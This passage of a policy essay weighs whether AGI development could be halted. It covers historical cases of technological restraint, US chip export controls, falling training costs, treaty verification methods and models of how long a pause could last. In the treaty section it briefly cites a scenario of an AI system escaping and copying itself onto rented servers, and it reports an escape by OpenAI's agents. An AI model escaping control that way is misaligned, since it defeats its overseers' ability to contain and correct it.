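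Grace reads history more hopefully. She lists technologies that people have held back out of caution, including fracking, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or human genetic modification, despite little explicit coordination, and a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

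That argument is convincing about economic forces but less so about military ones, because getting a vaccine thirty years late gives a government no reason to fear its neighbours. Grace has a better argument for the military case. She points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty or inspectors, because people know that sand is bad for them. If governments knew that superintelligence would kill whoever built it, they wouldn't need much persuading not to build it. At present they don't agree on this, so the argument shows only how restraint might become easy.

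Maas's examples include more weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States also dropped several space-based missile defense systems, partly because of treaty commitments. These were strategic technologies during an arms race, where Dafoe's theory predicts the least restraint. But smaller bombs serve most military purposes as well as one the size Teller planned, so some of these cases may only show that states don't build weapons they don't need.

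Maas argues that we underestimate how often restraint happens. People remember the weapons that were built despite arms control, but pay little attention to projects that were never built. When historians notice one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. A later essay on the same theme, *No True Scotland*, compares the problem to wooden towers that stood near modern Peshawar in the second century. They were taller than almost anything in Rome, but few people have heard of them because they burned down.

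This is a real bias, but secret programmes leave few traces too. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a vast weapons programme of that kind for about two decades. To outsiders, this looked like restraint for years. Some of Maas's cases may also be ordinary failures. One is the Strategic Computing Initiative, the disappointing American AI programme of the 1980s, and cancelling a project because it isn't working isn't restraint. Maas also says that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries were probably a major reason.

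We also can't get a probability from the number of cases, because nobody knows how many strategic technologies states have considered. If they gave up 160, restraint is normal if they considered 200 but rare if they considered 20,000. *No True Scotland* argues that we should at least count unusual and premodern cases, because people who exclude them often do so by defining a serious civilisation as one that developed the expected technologies. That objection is fair, but counting Tokugawa Japan doesn't establish how relevant it is to a world in which the United States and China watch each other constantly.

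Maas acknowledges that AI differs from the technologies that states abandoned. Many of those took a long time to develop, made no money along the way, belonged to a single institution or disgusted the public. AI companies earn money from every improvement, and several of them compete. Of these conditions, only public aversion has clearly moved in favour of restraint since Maas wrote in 2022. The historical cases show that powerful technologies are sometimes given up, but we can't use them to estimate the odds for one that is profitable at every step, that several rivals want, and that a ban might have to stop without exception.

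### Why AI might be easier to stop than the bomb

Fernando Borretti thinks that AI is in some ways an unusually easy target for prevention. In *On Inevitability* (2026), he objects to the word "inevitable" because it gives no time frame, which lets people move from "this will happen some day" to "we might as well do it now". Everyone dies eventually, but that is no reason to die today. Borretti suggests saying "n-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. One can then ask someone who thinks AGI is 5-inevitable about the next five years.

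Borretti denies that superintelligence is inevitable on that kind of timescale, asking, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" By Borretti's count, only two companies are really at the frontier, both in the same city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. The same small group of researchers moves between the leading laboratories, and only the United States and China are in the race. Nuclear weapons once looked much harder to contain, because Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them and even North Korea managed to build them.

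Borretti's count of two companies is too low, since Google and several Chinese developers aren't far behind. Borretti also exaggerates in calling nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere", when China is building dozens of reactors. But the main point still holds. A government that wanted to stop the most advanced work would know where to find it, which wasn't true of encryption software. However, the work is concentrated in a few companies because of today's methods. This concentration supports the view that a few governments could halt AGI soon, but gives much less support to the view that they could go on preventing it for decades.

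Borretti answers the worry about China by saying that the Chinese government doesn't want to destroy the world either. For that to prevent AGI, the American and Chinese governments would both have to see the danger and be able to check on each other. Even if both wanted to stop, they might disagree about who should stop first.

### The rule on remote chips

A recent American rule shows how much a government can do by controlling chips. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing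 performance, a US government measure for comparing chips, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared the chips would be diverted.

Chinese AI companies expect US restrictions to slow them down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that Chinese models could be set back by up to nine months. A company could still reach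 the same point a year later, even if its prospects were as bad as the headline of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* suggests.

It is too early to check these expectations. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says that flagship releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 are already late, but attributes this partly to OpenAI and Anthropic making it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers.

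If Moonshot is right, one government acting alone can halve the speed at which a leading foreign developer releases models. That is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can even slow AI down, but it shows only a delay, and only for one side. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it wants to protect national security while promoting American technology around the world. The rule was not designed to stop AGI, and it might even bring AGI closer by encouraging China to make better chips. It could help with a slowdown if the United States used its longer lead to be more careful, as Amodei has proposed, but a government that wanted only to win would use the lead to get further ahead.

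### Cheaper models and copied models

The best technical argument that AGI can't be stopped is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Reaching 75% accuracy on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, and less than a tenth of a cent under 18 months later. A ban that depends on AGI being expensive seems unlikely to work for long.

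But that figure measures the cost of using a model that has already been developed, so it shows how fast an ability spreads once it exists. For a ban, the cost of training a new model matters more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level has historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A treaty that only limited the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the limit, until inspectors had to worry about ordinary home computers.

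Better algorithms come from research, so the rate isn't a law of nature. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that if countries made such research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Suppose, to keep things simple, that progress slows in proportion to effort. The computing power needed to train a given model would then fall as follows:

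| Research effort that remains | After ten years | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 59,000-fold | 200-trillion-fold |
| 10% | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| 1% | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |

The thirty-year figure in the top row is not credible, because no trend of this kind lasts that long. Progress would also probably slow less than research effort, since the remaining researchers could pursue the best ideas first. Still, the table shows why controls on chips alone might delay AGI by several years but couldn't prevent it for a generation. It also shows why MIRI's researchers want to restrict research, although they call this "normally a bad idea". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also says that a cap on computing power would not pause progress by itself.

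Published models also make AGI harder to prevent, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make a model work) and no government can get all the copies back. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are already available this way. These models fall short of AGI, but the longer governments wait, the better the models that a secret project can start from. If a downloaded model could do AI research, such a project could use it in place of human researchers, whom investigators could interview or follow.

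Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers in a similar way. Determinists can point out that other laboratories soon copy whatever one achieves, but a follower can copy only what a leader has already done. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes twelve months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. The numbers come from an invented scenario, but more generally, the more followers depend on copying, the more a halt among the leaders would slow everyone.

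Rivalry between states remains the most serious obstacle to preventing AGI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't make others comply, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, and AGI might be further off. They give good reason to think that a pause by one country would be of little use, and they also indicate how much difference each additional country makes.

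### What a treaty would have to check

In 2025 Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to work out what halting AI development would require. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took several times the upper limit to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. The treaty is aimed at superintelligence, but it would halt development before anyone built AGI that could automate AI research, so it would also prevent AGI while it lasted.

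Large training runs are fairly easy to detect, because they need thousands of specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make. Research is much harder to detect. Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize), found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Researchers could therefore legally own enough chips under the treaty to make the next such discovery without any inspector knowing. Scher calls computing on that scale "effectively undetectable".

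An idea that works on eight chips often fails on thousands, so cheats would eventually have to test their ideas on a larger and more visible scale. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to push the frontier forward, few enough for governments to monitor. Scher lists 28 methods of checking, including code reviews by AI, resident inspectors like those in American nuclear plants, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. An American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Other methods are less useful in practice than in theory. The treaty against chemical weapons lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

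These methods might be good enough to catch a company or a group of academics. A secret state project would be harder to catch, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed. The number of human experts also matters less once AI does the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They warned that if AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. By the autumn of 2026 AI was already speeding up its own development considerably. So the treaty may already be too weak, and a stronger one would interfere with far more people.

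In an ordinary treaty, a single member that breaks the rules can defeat the purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes schemes in which members hold keys to each other's AI data centres, so a single cautious member could halt development for everyone by withholding its key. This would work only for chips that the members had declared and locked, so they would still need to search for secret data centres.

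All of this assumes that governments want a treaty, and Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines how it might arise. In one of its scenarios, an AI system escapes, copies itself onto rented servers and is caught, and the fright leads countries towards slowing down. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a milder event of the same sort. Calls for a slowdown and a few weeks' delay at two companies followed. One such scare evidently isn't enough to produce a treaty, though it had more effect on people than years of argument had.

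### How long a halt could last

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long the United States and China could keep to a pause if each was free to leave. Each would stay in only if it could detect a secret project and respond before the other got decisively ahead. During the pause, both countries stop training more capable models but keep building data centres, and in Gan's example computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and gets ahead sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months two years later.

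As the countries have less time to respond, they must monitor each other more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both sides also carry out safety research that the other can verify, the pause becomes worth more and lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting. Two evenly matched countries would have even less time to respond.

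These figures don't predict how long a real agreement would last. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, and the model leaves out the risk of inspectors stealing military secrets, which could make monitoring much more expensive. But the model shows that an agreement can be stable when countries sign it and later become unstable without anyone changing their mind, which both sides tend to miss. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is about twice as long as Gan's best result.

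A pause becomes harder to maintain over time because the number of chips keeps growing. Countries that wanted a longer pause could also limit chip production, at considerable cost to the rest of the economy, and keep making inspection cheaper. On this account, a thirty-year pause isn't impossible, but it would take a much more demanding treaty than a two-year pause would, and governments would have to keep strengthening it.

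### What ten or thirty years would be worth

Whether to attempt any of this depends on what a delay would be worth. To be as generous as possible to those who want AGI soon, suppose again that safe AGI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. About 600 million people would then die during a ten-year delay, and 1.8 billion during a thirty-year delay. The table shows how many of the eight billion people alive today could expect to survive and benefit. An optimist puts the risk of extinction at 1% now and zero after a delay. A pessimist puts it at 90% now, 70% after ten years of safety research and 30% after thirty. A third person also puts it at 90% now but thinks a delay wouldn't reduce it.

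| | No delay | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 7.9 billion | 7.4 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Pessimist who expects research to help | 0.8 billion | 2.2 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Pessimist who expects no help | 0.8 billion | 0.7 billion | 0.6 billion |

For the optimist, even a ten-year delay would be a terrible waste, but for the first pessimist, a thirty-year delay would save billions of people. The second pessimist would also gain from a delay, because most of the people who don't live to see safe AGI would still get ten or thirty more years of life. The table omits these extra years because it counts only people who live to see safe AGI.

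On this way of counting, even a ten-year delay that removed all the risk would be worthwhile only if the present risk were above 7.5%. For a thirty-year delay, the figure is 22.5%. This conflicts with the position of Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades and say that even a 10% risk should be enough to justify one. At a 10% risk, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk below about 3%, and a thirty-year delay could never be worthwhile. They believe the true risk is much higher, which would support their argument, but a 10% risk isn't enough by itself.

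If AGI prevented only a third of deaths, the thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 7.5%. The thresholds also don't count anyone not yet born. Grace observes that reaching a marvellous future a little late is fine for future generations, but people alive now could die just before it begins. Someone who cares about future generations as much as about this one would accept a long delay for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

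Borretti wouldn't accept AGI after the delay either if it made people economically useless. On that view, a ten-year delay is valuable mainly as a chance to agree on another one. Most people who propose a halt expect it to end, and Scher and colleagues list conditions for lifting theirs, including a years-long record of solving safety problems. A government that signed such a treaty could leave its successors to decide whether to prevent AGI for good. They would know more about the danger and, unless the treaty had held back research, could build AGI much more cheaply.
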